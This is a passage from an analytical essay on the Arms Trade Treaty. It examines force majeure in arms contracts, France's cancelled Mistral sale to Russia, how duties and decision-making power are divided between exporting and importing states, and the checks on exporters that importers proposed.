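A valid claim costs the buyer an extra $78 million in the second row, or 13% of the contract price, and $178 million in the third. Whether the seller may keep part of the advance depends on the contract and its governing law. Under English law, for example, a court may let the seller keep some of it to cover expenses when an outside event has made the contract impossible to perform.

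India's phrase "without consequences" is therefore too strong for the seller, which normally has to return at least part of the money. It fits the exporting state better, which in this example pays nothing in any of the three rows. The table also leaves out the years the buyer's air force spends without the helicopters, a loss that damages would not make up for in a war.

### France's cancelled Mistral warships

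The best-known test of the problem came soon after the vote, over a French sale of ships to Russia, which had also abstained. In January 2011 the two countries signed an intergovernmental agreement on building Mistral-class ships, which carry helicopters and troops. In June the mostly state-owned French naval shipbuilder DCNS signed a contract for two of them with Rosoboronexport, Russia's arms export agency. The price, including landing craft added later, was €1.2 billion.

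Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then intervened covertly in eastern Ukraine. On 24 November, with the first ship ready, the French government told DCNS that it was postponing its examination of the export licence. The company's chief executive, Hervé Guillou, told a parliamentary committee that DCNS then declared force majeure under Article 14 of the contract, which protected it for 183 days (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Hervé Guillou, président-directeur général de DCNS*, 2015). Without that protection, he said, DCNS might have had to pay for another builder to supply the ships, plus penalties, and could have lost between €1.5 billion and €2 billion.

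This is close to the sequence India had described: a signed contract, a government that withheld the licence, and a seller that claimed to be excused. But no tribunal ruled on the claim. Guillou's lawyers expected three or four years of arbitration and penalties of about €1 billion if France broke off the deal. Pierre Lellouche, an opposition deputy, asked why the government assumed it would lose, arguing that Russia's own conduct had forced France to block the licence.

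The two governments settled on 5 August 2015. According to Defense.info's *A French Defence Update* (2023), France repaid €949.75 million, of which €892.9 million was for advances and €56.8 million for other costs. It paid no interest or penalties. Russia had reportedly asked for €1.16 billion to cover its advance and its spending on preparing bases, sailors and helicopters (The Moscow Times, 2015, citing the newspaper Kommersant). If those figures are right, Russia recovered its whole advance but only about a fifth of the further costs it claimed. The result resembles the second row of the table, in which a valid claim excuses the seller from damages but not from a refund.

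France took back the ships and sold them to Egypt. Its national audit office later put the total cost of the affair at €409 million, about a third of the contract price, according to ECA Watch's *The French Mistral* (2023). The state bore much of the loss because the export insurer Coface had covered the contract on the government's behalf.

The treaty probably played little or no part in the cancellation, since it was not yet in force when France postponed the licence. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Vauzelle, 2015), the parliamentary report on the settlement, attributes the decision to Russia's conduct in Ukraine and calls it a sovereign choice of the French government. It quotes the European Union's 2008 rules on arms exports, which require a refusal if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the arms aggressively against another country. It also mentions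 that France stopped a contract for Milan missiles with Libya in 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's government was violently suppressing an uprising. The treaty did bind France by the time it formally refused the two licences, in June and August 2015, but the decision no longer depended on the treaty.

Article 26(2) would not have saved the sale. Russia was not a party to the treaty, so the article did not protect its 2011 agreement with France. Even if Russia had been a party, France could have refused the licences on foreign policy grounds and under EU rules, without citing the treaty. Russia was still in a stronger position than most buyers because the French government had made promises of its own. According to Guillou, the prime minister promised in a June 2011 letter to do everything possible to ensure that DCNS carried out the contract in full.

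### Protection in the contract itself

India could protect itself against a force majeure claim without changing the treaty. Under its 2016 standard defence contract, reproduced in IDSA's *COVID-19 Should Qualify as Force Majeure in Defence Contracts*, acts of the seller's government do not count as force majeure. IDSA says this term guards against foreign governments that disrupt a contract for geopolitical reasons. In the helicopter example, it would put the buyer in the first row of the table whatever reason the exporting state gave, including the treaty. Mehta had announced something similar on 28 March 2013, saying that India would take measures to keep its agreements and contracts stable and predictable.

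A company that accepts such a term carries the risk of its own government's decisions, so it will charge for that risk or may decline to bid. A large buyer like India can often insist on the term anyway, but a small country that buys a few patrol boats may have to accept the seller's standard contract. Protection for contracts in the treaty would have helped these weaker buyers most.

India also asks for promises from the exporting state. Under the 2020 procurement rules of India's Ministry of Defence, foreign manufacturers that want to build aircraft, submarines or armoured vehicles with an Indian partner must say whether they have consulted their governments and whether the necessary licences will be granted. Where required, they must supply a letter of assurance from their government, which an intergovernmental agreement may support. These promises are more useful than the assurances The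 Hindu reported in 2013, in which France and Russia told India that they would keep the treaty out of future contracts. France must apply Article 7 to its exports whether or not a contract mentions it, and the Mistral case showed that France could also stop a delivery for its own reasons.

India wanted predictability from sellers but did not offer it in return. A July 2020 draft of its standard terms let the Indian ministry terminate a contract at any time by written notice. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2020) pointed out that the clause had "public interest" in its heading but did not require termination to be in the public interest.

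## Balance of obligations: who carries the duties, who decides and who profits

On the day of the vote, France's delegate told the General Assembly that concerns about the predictability of arms contracts were "well grounded", and that it had been important to strike a balance between exporters and importers. The United States called the treaty balanced, while India and the Arab Group called it unbalanced. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the afternoon meeting, Sweden argued that the text was balanced because nobody was entirely satisfied with it. This is weak evidence of balance, because some states can still be far less satisfied than others.

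The delegates were also using one word for several things. A balance of obligations means that a treaty shares duties, rights and accountability fairly between exporting and importing states. There are at least four ways to judge whether it does:

- how many duties each side has
- who has the power to decide whether a sale goes ahead
- whom the deciding state must answer to
- whose arms companies gain from the rules

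A treaty can balance states' duties and still leave exporters to decide who receives arms. During the negotiations, Iran asked for a text that would "strike a balance between the rights, obligations, and interests" of both sides. When it explained its vote against the treaty, it objected to exporters' power, saying that the right to import arms depended on their "extremely subjective assessment". Both statements appear in *Progressives, Pariahs and Sceptics*, a May 2013 essay in E-International Relations by Anna Stavrianakis, an arms trade scholar at the University of Sussex.

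### Counting the duties

In treaty language, "shall" creates a duty, while "may" and "is encouraged to" do not. The table applies this rule to Articles 3 to 16 of the text the UN General Assembly adopted. It counts one duty for each numbered paragraph that contains a "shall" for the parties, and one for each article without numbered paragraphs.

| Articles | Exporting states only | Importing states only | All parties, or states in another role |
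|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4, ammunition and parts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, general implementation | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 6, prohibitions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 7, export assessment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, import | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 and 10, transit and brokering | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 11, diversion | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 12, records | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13, reporting | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 14, enforcement | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 and 16, cooperation and assistance | 0 | 0 | 4 |
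| Total | 10 | 2 | 22 |

The treaty places ten duties only on exporting states and two only on importing states. Many of the other 22 duties also weigh more on exporters. Article 6, for example, covers every kind of transfer, so an importing state must also refuse a delivery that would break an arms embargo. But a state that licenses thousands of exports a year has to apply the article far more often than one that makes a few arms purchases.

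Importers also have light duties. They must regulate arms imports only "where necessary", and may choose how. The Small Arms Survey compares this with two global and seven regional agreements on small arms, most of which require a system of import licences or authorizations. The treaty obliges a state to keep records of its exports, but only encourages it to keep records of its imports.

The duties required more change from some states than from others, which the count does not show. According to the Small Arms Survey, some exporting states kept the duties vague because they wanted to promise no more than they already did. Canada argued that the treaty should not require states to "regulate" arms brokers, and the final article on brokering was weak. The American government said the treaty would require "no changes to US laws or regulations". European Union members already followed stricter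 rules of their own. These governments had to change little to meet the ten duties, while a country without a licensing system needs a new law, a new office and trained staff.

This burden is hardest to justify for small states that export no arms. Article 5 requires every party to maintain a control system and a control list. During the negotiations, these states worried about spending scarce resources on export controls they did not need. Under Article 16, a party "in a position to do so" must provide assistance when another asks, but each party decides for itself whether it is in that position. Australia had promised 1 million Australian dollars for a fund to help poorer countries.

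### Duties that are also powers

The objectors could accept this count and still call the text unbalanced, because most of the exporters' duties under Article 7 are also powers. At each step of the export assessment, the exporting state makes a judgement about the buyer. Similarly, a law that requires banks to check a borrower's income before lending puts nearly all the duties on the bank, but the borrower may be refused a loan as a result.

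Giving exporters more duties to assess buyers would weaken the importers' position. Article 7(4) requires the exporting state to consider the risk of violence against women and children, which gives it another subject on which to judge the buyer. Even the importers' duty to supply information under Article 8 serves the exporter's assessment.

European Union rules require member states to consider whether an arms purchase fits the buyer's economic capacity, so that poor countries do not overspend on weapons. Stavrianakis reports in her later article, *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, that several developing countries insisted on keeping any such language out of the treaty. They succeeded, which left exporting states with one duty fewer and gave importing states more freedom. The same countries also obtained the requirement that exporting states be objective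 and non-discriminatory. Importing states therefore had some influence on the text, but they gained no say in the decisions made under it.

Exporting states are also less accountable than importing states under the treaty. An importing state must ensure that the exporting state gets the information it requests, in line with the importer's national laws. The exporting state must also answer questions about a licence, but only "subject to its national laws, practices or policies". Under this wording, a ministry could refuse to answer by citing a secrecy policy it had adopted without asking its parliament. The parties' conference cannot overturn a licensing decision, so an exporting government answers mainly to its own parliament, courts and voters, none of whom represent the importing state.

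Morocco voted for the treaty but raised the same concern. It told the Assembly that the text had problems of balance, and that exporting states had a specific responsibility to apply it justly, equitably and transparently.

### Levelling the playing field

The claim of commercial bias starts from exporting states' undisguised wish to make their competitors meet standards they already met themselves. Álvarez Martínez, writing for the academic news service 360info, explains that the treaty gave European exporters a chance to raise overseas rivals' standards and avoid being undercut. European arms companies took a strong interest once the negotiations gathered momentum, and coordinated their positions with their national ministries. The American government said the treaty "gives American manufacturers a better competitive position".

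An invented example shows how a common standard can shift a sale to an established exporter and raise the price. A European shipyard offers patrol boats for €102 million, including €2 million for export paperwork and checks on the end user. A rival in a country without such rules offers similar boats for €101 million and wins the order. The rival's country then joins the treaty and introduces the same checks, which raises its shipyard's price to €103 million. The next buyer chooses the European boats and pays €1 million more than the first buyer did, although the treaty has put no new duty on that buyer.

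Buyers with poor records have more to lose than €1 million. When exporters have different standards, a government refused by one can try another. Common standards remove that option. Campaigners want them for this reason, because otherwise a refusal only moves the sale to a less careful exporter. The standards that protect the European shipyard may therefore also protect civilians, and the exporters' commercial motive does not by itself show that the rule is unfair.

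Russia thought the real motive was commercial. Its deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, called the humanitarian language "a poorly disguised attempt to create a useful instrument against competitors". But the treaty has been a poor instrument against competitors because it binds only those that join, and Russia did not. A competitor that does join can keep its customers by interpreting "overriding risk" more loosely than the Europeans do.

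The wording of Article 7 is better evidence of exporters' influence. Earlier regional rules, such as the European Union's, did not require states to consider whether an export might contribute to peace and security. Stavrianakis reports that the American delegation insisted on adding this consideration and on the word "overriding". According to the Small Arms Survey, the vast majority of the states that spoke on the subject wanted "substantial" instead. The United States, the largest exporter, thus prevailed on the treaty's central test, and then never became a party. However, this wording mainly makes sales easier to approve, so it is more likely to harm civilians in the countries that receive the arms than governments that fear being refused them.

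### Own forces, gifts and production

The treaty also leaves out several ways in which weapons reach wars. Article 2(3), for example, exempts arms that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own. This exemption is most useful to countries that fight or keep bases overseas, such as France, Russia and the United States. An American air base overseas can receive bombs without any assessment, but a party to the treaty must assess an export of the same bombs to another government.

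The exemption also has an innocent explanation. A state that ships rifles to its own troops is not trading in them, and under the same rule an African government needs no export assessment to equip its battalion in a peacekeeping mission. The Small Arms Survey thinks the negotiators included the clause mostly to remove any doubt about this. The exemption ends if the state permanently gives the rifles to a local ally, because it no longer owns them.

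Whether the treaty covers gifts and loans is disputed. A 2011 draft defined a transfer as a change of title or control together with movement across a border, so payment didn't matter. The final text doesn't define the term. In October 2013, Switzerland circulated a declaration stating that exports and the other listed activities include gifts, loans and leases. New Zealand had already recorded a similar view.

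The Small Arms Survey finds support in Article 2(3) for the reading that transfers include more than sales. The article exempts a state moving its own weapons, and the negotiators would not have needed this exemption if only sales counted as transfers. The argument is good but not conclusive, since treaties often include clauses only to remove doubt.

The treaty's omission of gifts and loans does not fit the charge of Western commercial bias well, because China was the main opponent of mentioning them. According to Stavrianakis, China's delegation was under pressure from its military and wanted to protect Chinese military aid to other developing countries. Large Western donors also benefit from the omission, but governments that give weapons away to gain influence have a different interest from companies trying to sell them.

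The treaty does not limit how many weapons a state may make or stockpile. Suppose that two neighbouring countries each bombed villages in their last three offensives. One builds its own attack helicopters and the other orders 12 from abroad. Only the second needs an exporting state's approval, although both put villagers in equal danger. North Korea complained during the negotiations of "inequalities existing in the conventional weapon production capacity". North Korea is not a sympathetic critic, but the inequality is real, and a treaty that covers only trade does not remove it.

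Some negotiators tried to make the treaty cover more activities. The 2011 draft included technology transfer and manufacture under foreign licence, in which a company in one country builds another country's design. An informal paper of July 2012 added production by the major producers and exporters. The final treaty included none of these items. This benefited exporters, but also India and Egypt, which build foreign weapons under licence and would have come under more scrutiny. China and India are also unlikely to have accepted limits on their own arms production.

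The Holy See, which has no arms industry to defend, regretted the text's "predominance of commercial or economic considerations" and its lack of attention to reducing demand for arms. It also wanted more on the principle of sufficiency, which holds that a state should have no more weapons than its legitimate defence requires. A treaty based on that principle might have been more balanced, because it would have restricted both exporting and importing states, but it would also have been a disarmament treaty, which is much harder to negotiate.

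### A humanitarian success or cover for Western exports

Scholars disagree about how much humanitarian aims changed the treaty. Many describe the treaty as a success for human security, the idea that security policy should protect people as well as states. In their account, campaigners and the governments of countries harmed by arms flows pushed the treaty through, and the large exporters followed.

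Campaign groups circulated a draft convention in 2001, and Amnesty International, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms started the Control Arms campaign in October 2003, before either Britain or the United States supported a treaty. The British government announced its support in September 2004, and the United States still voted against the idea in 2006 and 2008.

Parts of the treaty also support the human security account. It names the reduction of human suffering as one of its purposes and covers small arms, which matter more to gangs and militias than to most arms companies' profits. It was the first arms transfer agreement to mention gender-based violence. Several states strongly resisted including it, but Iceland told the Assembly that 100 delegations had supported making it a binding criterion.

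The provision on gender-based violence was only a partial victory. The exporting state must take the risk of such violence into account, but the Small Arms Survey points out that the state need not refuse the sale unless the violence would also lead to one of the consequences listed in Article 7(1). If the negotiators had listed gender-based violence there as an example of a serious violation, an overriding risk of it would clearly have required the state to refuse the sale.

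Stavrianakis (2016), in *Legitimizing liberal militarism*, argues that a key effect of the treaty is to make Western arms exports and preparations for war look legitimate. Her evidence is mainly about the United States and the United Kingdom, whose governments defended their exports during the negotiations as moral and responsible. Because their own rules exceed the treaty's standards, either government can answer critics of a sale by saying that it already does more than international law requires, and she thinks this shields its exports from scrutiny. Her examples are arms for Egypt and the trade among Western states, which draws little criticism because the buyers are friendly countries.

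Her later article compares the treaty with the UN's 1994 *Human Development Report*, which made human security a formal programme. That report treated military aid, excessive military spending and the arms trade as causes of insecurity. It proposed phasing out military aid, regulating and eliminating subsidies for arms exports, and taxing arms sales to pay for peacekeeping. None of these proposals is in the Arms Trade Treaty. The comparison is telling because it judges the treaty by the programme's original aims rather than by those of its opponents.

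Both accounts can be partly right. Matthew Bolton and Katelyn James, whom Stavrianakis cites, see the treaty as a "melding" of the aims of campaigners and developing countries with the commercial and strategic interests of the major exporters. Their reading fits the drafting history best, since campaigners got human rights criteria into the treaty and the United States secured a loose threshold for applying them.

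Stavrianakis quotes governments to show that they used moral language, but her claim that the treaty shields exports is harder to establish because it has not always protected them. British courts examined the sales to Saudi Arabia, and Dutch campaigners relied on the treaty itself to stop exports of fighter parts for a time. The British sales later resumed, however, roughly as she would have predicted.

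She also argues that the sceptics' complaints of double standards deserve a hearing, even though many of the sceptical governments have bad records themselves. European states and the United States have armed rebel groups and authoritarian governments, used force abroad and then presented themselves as responsible actors. Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, complained that Western countries always say their own arms contribute to peace and security while Russia's are destabilizing. The American delegation added a question to Article 7 that lets Western countries make this claim officially.

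In E-International Relations, Stavrianakis also considers two replies to such complaints, that they are convenient cover for unscrupulous governments and that the abstaining states do not speak for the developing world. She accepts much of both. Russia was arming the Syrian government when it complained of double standards. Most developing countries voted yes, and India largely failed to win over the non-aligned states. But she argues that a complaint can be self-serving and still describe a real problem.

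Sibal himself called the ban on supplying arms for war crimes "unexceptionable", and an exporter's hypocrisy does not make that ban a bad rule. But it does give buyers a reason to want someone other than that exporter to apply it.

### What West African and Caribbean states wanted

Many importing states wanted the treaty and asked for stricter terms, which is the hardest fact for the objectors to explain. West African and Caribbean countries are not major arms exporters, so they had no companies to protect from cheaper rivals. Gangs in the Caribbean use smuggled guns, and weapons from Libya's arsenals helped start a war in Mali in 2012.

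These governments wanted more restrictions than they got. Both regional groups had raised the issue of arms transfers to non-state actors in the preparatory meetings. The Caribbean states and several African and Latin American ones also favoured a broad definition of "illicit" trade. China, India and Russia held that a transfer is illicit only if no government has authorized it. Under the broader definition, a government that authorizes a sale can still be responsible for an illicit transfer if the buyer will use the weapons against civilians. This would have placed more duties on exporting states and subjected more importing governments to scrutiny.

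West African states had already accepted such examination. Their regional convention bans transfers of small arms in principle, and a member that wants to import them for its own forces must apply to the bloc for an exemption. They could therefore ask exporting states for strict controls without demanding anything they had refused themselves.

The African Group, which negotiated for most of sub-Saharan Africa, began with a position closer to that of the sceptics and changed it after campaigners lobbied its members. The lobbyists included African churches and civil society groups, as well as other governments, and countries with armed violence at home had their own reasons to listen. The change therefore does not by itself show that Western campaigners dictated the group's views, as a critic might say.

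These states' support disproves the simplest version of the objection, that exporters wrote the treaty for themselves against importers' wishes. It does not show that the treaty is fair to every importer, because importers have different fears. India and Egypt buy expensive weapons and fear that an exporter will refuse them, which a strict export assessment makes more likely. Jamaica buys few weapons, so it risks little from a refusal. It has more to fear from guns reaching its gangs, which a strict assessment helps prevent.

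The West African and Caribbean states did not get everything they had asked for either. The treaty does not ban arming non-state actors. France credited its African colleagues with helping to get small arms and their ammunition covered, but Russia and the United States were among those that opposed including ammunition on the same terms as weapons, so ammunition got lighter rules. For example, the treaty's article on diversion does not apply if cartridges exported to West Africa are diverted to a militia.

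## Checks on exporters that importing states proposed

Several states that feared being refused arms also proposed ways to hold exporting states to account. Indonesia wanted an independent panel of experts in human rights and law, so that the exporting state would no longer decide alone what counts as a serious violation. Nicaragua wanted a phased appeal against political abuse of the treaty. The Arab Group had the longest list of proposals, which Kuwait presented on 28 March 2013, the last day of the final conference.

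According to the United Nations' *Statement by the representative of Kuwait*, the group wanted the treaty's operative paragraphs, the articles that bind the parties, to include a way to settle disputes over refusals, compulsory reporting of refusals, and an assistance fund that the major exporters would have to finance. It also wanted these paragraphs to emphasize the need for enough exporting and importing states to ratify the treaty.

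The text that the UN General Assembly adopted five days later has weaker provisions on the same subjects.

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | What the treaty has instead | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel (Indonesia) | The exporting state is the only judge of its own assessment | Article 17: a conference that reviews how the treaty is working | A body that examines individual decisions |
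| Phased appeal (Nicaragua); dispute settlement (Arab Group) | Exporting states can refuse for political reasons | Article 19: consultation, and settlement if both sides agree | A hearing that the exporting state cannot block |
| Compulsory reports on refusals (Arab Group) | A refused buyer may never learn the reason | Articles 7(6) and 8(3): information about authorizations | A duty to explain a refusal |
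| Fund financed by major exporters (Arab Group) | Poor countries need money for new control systems | Article 16: a voluntary trust fund | A duty to contribute |
| Ratification by enough exporters and importers (Arab Group) | The treaty can start without the states that trade most | Article 22: any 50 ratifications | A condition on which states ratify |
| Demands in the binding articles (Arab Group) | Promises to importing states have little legal force | Article 5(1): parties bear the principles in mind | A duty to act on those principles |

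### An independent panel

Indonesia's panel would have gone further than Egypt's benchmarks, because the exporting state would still have applied the benchmarks itself. Such a panel could assess the importing state, for example by reporting whether its army has committed serious violations, or review the exporting state's decision on a particular order. Assessing the importer is easier, because UN investigators already collect much of the evidence. To review a decision, the panel would need the exporting state's file, which may contain intelligence and commercial secrets.

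An exporting state could ignore the panel's findings unless the treaty made them binding. Like court review of licences, binding findings could stop a sale but not require one. A buyer with a good record would therefore gain only a public statement that its record was good.

That statement could still have some value. A panel would probably have supported refusing rifles to Indonesia during the East Timor violence of 1999. A few years later, it might have found that the risk had fallen, or that it had not because the army was fighting separatists in Aceh. Either finding would have been more credible than the judgement of the American government, which also had other aims.

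The large exporters would almost certainly have rejected binding review. Even the World Trade Organization, whose rulings are binding, lets members take any action on the arms trade that they consider necessary for their essential security. When its panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, the United States replied that the organization had no authority to review decisions about national security. Since the United States rejects such review even for steel, it will not let outsiders overrule its decisions on exporting fighter aircraft.

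An advisory body is more realistic, and the parties could create one without amending the treaty, since Article 17 lets their conference set up subsidiary bodies. In a SIPRI paper on the treaty's forums, Roberto Dondisch (2021) proposed a technical body with one chair from a mainly exporting country and one from a mainly importing country. A state could use it to question another state's licensing decision without a diplomatic confrontation. Dondisch argued that no country should grant a licence it is unwilling to defend in such a forum. Importing states mainly wanted exporters to defend their refusals, but the design would allow questions about both refusals and approvals. The parties have not adopted the proposal, and in 2026 they still used the three working groups they had when Dondisch wrote.

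### The conference's record on individual exports

The parties' annual conference is the treaty's closest equivalent to Indonesia's proposed panel. Article 17 requires it to review implementation and consider questions of interpretation. That mandate is broad enough to include a dispute over a particular export, though the conference does not appear ever to have reviewed one.

Campaigners have tried to start such a review since the early conferences. The Stimson Center reported that in 2016 Control Arms suggested an agenda item on how states were applying the treaty and was rebuffed. Zambia was the only government to speak about the urgency of discussing arms transfers and possible violations. The Arms Control Association's *States Avoid Discussing Controversial Arms Trade* (2017) reported that the parties again generally avoided formal discussion of controversial sales the following year,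 especially those to Saudi Arabia.

A few governments gave their views on the legality of particular transfers in 2017, 2020 and 2022, including arms used by Venezuela and arms used in Yemen, the Palestinian territories and Ukraine. The conference took no decision and opened no inquiry. In 2026 the campaign group Maat for Peace asked the implementation working group to discuss exports bound for Sudan. Control Arms noted that delegations expressed concern but committed to no follow-up.

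According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the parties at the August conference endorsed the chart for assessing the risk of gender-based violence, called on states to regulate brokers, and adopted a code of conduct for their own meetings. They made no finding about any state's exports.

None of these cases was a complaint from a refused buyer. Importing states, like exporters, have a reason to keep export decisions out of the conference. If a government asked the conference to discuss why it was refused helicopters, much of the discussion would be about its own air force. An urgent complaint would also have to wait for the annual session unless two-thirds of the parties, or 79 of the present 118, supported an extraordinary meeting.

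Importing states may also have less influence at the conference than their numbers suggest. Dondisch found that attendance had fallen almost every year up to 2020, and some delegates from non-exporting countries felt the meetings did not deal with their concerns. Small developing countries often have few or no diplomats in Geneva, where most meetings take place. A sponsorship programme that helps delegates attend had received $1.73 million from ten donor states by July 2026 (ATT Secretariat, 2026).

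In August 2026, 91 of the 118 parties took part. Six of the states that had abstained in 2013 took part: China and Ecuador as parties, Angola, Bahrain and Eswatini as signatories, and Qatar as an observer.

### Appeals against a refusal

Nicaragua and the Arab Group wanted individual buyers to have a remedy when an exporter refused a sale. Nicaragua proposed an appeal in phases, which would presumably have begun with talks between the two governments and ended with some kind of ruling. The Arab Group said that a way to settle disputes over refusals would guarantee to importing states that exporters did not politicize the treaty.

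Article 19 provides only the first of these phases. Under it, parties "shall consult" about a dispute, so an exporting party may not decline to talk. Mediation, arbitration and a court case all require both sides' consent. The dispute must also concern the treaty's interpretation or application, and an exporting state that refused an order on grounds of national policy can argue that the dispute concerns neither.

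There appears to be no public record of any party using Article 19. Governments may still consult about refusals, since the treaty does not require them to report such talks. But an importing state has little to bargain with if it cannot take the exporter to court without the exporter's consent.

Exporting states could object that appeals would delay urgent refusals. Suppose an appeal could take nine months, with 30 days for talks, 60 for mediation and 180 for a ruling. Suppose also that an exporting state has delivered eight of 12 attack helicopters when the buyer's army seizes power and starts shooting protesters. If deliveries had to continue during the appeal, the last four could arrive months before the ruling.

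The solution is to let a refusal stand until the appeal ends, but the delay then harms the buyer. A government replacing old aircraft in peacetime may be able to wait nine months, but one that needs spare parts during an invasion could lose the war before the tribunal rules in its favour. Faster hearings would help a little, though a tribunal cannot easily decide in two weeks whether a refusal was political.

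A ruling would also fail to get the buyer its helicopters. No exporting state would accept an order to deliver weapons, and a declaration that the exporter had discriminated would only embarrass it.

Compensation might work better than an order to supply. In the earlier example of a $600 million contract, a valid force majeure claim left the buyer with a loss of at least $120 million, and the exporting state paid nothing. Letting an appeal body charge that state for part of the loss when a refusal was discriminatory would meet much of India's complaint about refusals "without consequences", and the state would still be free to refuse. Exporters would have resisted this too, but it would intrude less on their security decisions than an order would.

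### Reasons for refusals

A buyer can make little use of an appeal if it does not know why the exporting state refused the licence. Dondisch considers the rules on information and consultation the most important part of the treaty for some importing countries. But Articles 7(6) and 8(3) cover only licences that are pending or granted, and no article obliges an exporting state to explain a refusal.

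A buyer may learn the reasons indirectly if the exporting state proposes precautions under Article 7(2). An offer to train the buyer's pilots, for example, reveals what the exporting state is worried about. But the exporting state only has to consider such measures, and it can do that without contacting the buyer.

Reports on refused transfers would have been among the easiest of the Arab Group's demands for exporters to accept, because some exporters already publish their refusals at home. France and Norway include them in their annual reports to parliament, according to the treaty's working group on transparency and reporting. In August 2026 the conference asked the Secretariat to study whether parties could share such reports on the restricted part of its website. Sharing would be voluntary, and only parties and signatories would have access, which would exclude India and Indonesia.

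The parties underuse the existing tools. The same part of the website has an information exchange platform, which no state has used for its intended purpose. The Secretariat asked the parties why, but only 20 had responded by March 2026, and most of those blamed a lack of awareness. Reporting is incomplete even where the treaty makes it compulsory. Ten months after the deadline, 68% of the parties required to report on their 2024 trade had done so. States had made 31% of all submitted reports available only to other parties. Amnesty International's *Diplomats meet in Geneva to discuss landmark Arms Trade Treaty* (2017) points out that the treaty has no independent way to verify compliance with its transfer rules, so outsiders depend on public reports.

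Exporting states could reasonably object to publishing intelligence about a buyer, but they could tell the buyer in confidence which part of Article 7 the refusal was based on. Some buyers would also prefer this, since a public report that a government was refused rifles because its police might shoot protesters could do more harm than no report. A confidential reason would let the buyer answer the concern or offer precautions, though it would not be enough to prove discrimination.

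### Who pays for the trust fund

The Arab Group wanted major producers and exporters to finance a fund that would help developing countries carry out their duties under the treaty. Article 16 created a fund but only encourages parties to contribute. The ATT Secretariat's *Report on the Work of the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF)* (2026) shows that the fund had received $13.77 million from 30 states by July 2026, or about $1.4 million a year since its first appeal in 2016.

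The size of a donor's arms industry has little to do with what it gives. Japan, Finland and Germany have together provided 61% of the money:

| Donor | Contributions, 2016 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $3.00 million |
| Finland | $2.97 million |
| Germany | $2.48 million |
| Switzerland | $0.72 million |
| United Kingdom | $0.42 million |
| France | $0.35 million |
| Madagascar | $0.01 million |
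| China | 0 |
| Italy | 0 |

Finland has given the fund more than eight times as much as France, one of the world's largest arms exporters. Madagascar, which has received help from the fund, has given slightly more than Poland.

The fund is useful but small. By the 2025 round, its selection committee had approved 119 projects, of which states later withdrew 13. The other 106 went to 48 states, mostly in Africa, and paid for draft laws, control lists and the training of more than 5,000 people, among other things. In 2026 the committee provisionally approved 13 of 34 applications. Funding all 34 at the past average of about $96,000 each would have cost $3.3 million, more than twice the fund's average yearly income. Contributions are declining, and the Secretariat says the fund can no longer support every proposal.

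A compulsory levy of 0.01% on arms exports could raise up to about $2.7 million a year, nearly twice what the fund receives now. Only parties to the treaty would pay it, and Alley's figures for 2020 imply that they accounted for at most 38% of recorded exports. The estimate applies that share to the UN's 2013 figure of $70 billion a year for the arms trade.

Some states would probably not pay even then. The parties must already contribute towards the conference and the Secretariat, and in August 2026 the conference again expressed concern about unpaid contributions and warned that they put future meetings at risk.

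Voluntary funding also gives donors some control over who benefits. Under the fund's terms of reference, published by the ATT Secretariat, donors can reserve their money for states that have joined the treaty. Other states may receive help if they have clearly committed to joining, and the Secretariat's list of projects includes Fiji and Sudan, which both abstained in 2013. Recipients also have some say, since the committee appointed in August 2026 includes Sierra Leone and the Philippines. Donors would have less reason to expect such control if funding were compulsory.

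This proposal would address a different problem from the others. It would make the treaty cheaper for countries that need a licensing office, but would not limit what an exporting state may do when one of those countries orders arms.

### Which states had to ratify

The treaty entered into force after 50 states ratified it, regardless of how many weapons they traded. The Arab Group asked only that the text underline the value of ratification by enough exporters and importers, which would not have changed the threshold. Requiring those ratifications before the treaty took effect would have addressed the risk that it would bind small traders but not the states that dominate the market.

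If a treaty cannot enter into force until particular states ratify it, each of those states has a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, and it is still not in force because some of them have not ratified. India opposed that treaty partly because the list included India. If the Arms Trade Treaty had required ratification by the United States and Russia, it would not be in force today either.

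A treaty can base its threshold for entry into force on shares of trade, without naming particular states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and took just over seven years to enter into force. A similar rule requiring parties to account for half the world's arms exports would have kept the Arms Trade Treaty out of force at least until 2020, when its parties had at most 38%. During that time, importing states would have avoided the treaty's export assessments, but exporting states could still have refused to sell them arms, with no treaty duty to be objective. Countries that wanted protection from smuggled guns would have lost more from the delay.

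### Principles in the binding articles

The Arab Group complained that the text contained no obligation to apply the treaty honestly, objectively and without politics. This was partly wrong, because Articles 5 and 7 require states to be objective and non-discriminatory. The treaty's other principles appear before Article 1, outside the binding articles.

Moving the principles could have helped either the buyer or the exporting state. If an exporting state asked about a buyer's police, the buyer could have cited non-intervention in a state's domestic affairs, and the exporting state could have replied by citing respect for human rights and the laws of war. Without a body to decide between them, the exporting state's reading would still have determined whether the arms were shipped.

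The Arab Group also wanted "end user" to replace "end usage" throughout the text, a smaller demand that would have changed the treaty more. To check the end user, an exporting state only has to ask whether the rifles will reach the army named in the contract. To check the end use, it must also ask what the army will do with them. Dondisch regards this attention to use as the treaty's main distinguishing feature. Removing it would have reduced exporters' discretion, but it would also have harmed the civilians the treaty is supposed to protect.

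The parties could still add any of these checks. Since December 2020, Article 20 has allowed them to propose amendments, which the conference may consider every three years. With the present membership, 60 parties would have to support considering a proposal. If consensus failed and all 91 parties that attended in 2026 voted, 69 would have to vote yes. The amendment would take effect only after 60 parties had formally accepted it, and it would bind only those that did. An exporting state that did not want to explain its refusals could therefore decline to accept it.

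## Whether the stated objections explain the votes

The reason a government gives in its explanation of vote may not be why it voted that way. A stated objection explains the vote only if the government would have voted differently without it. A government that wants rifles for an abusive police force will not say so in the General Assembly, but it can truthfully complain that the treaty's criteria are vague.

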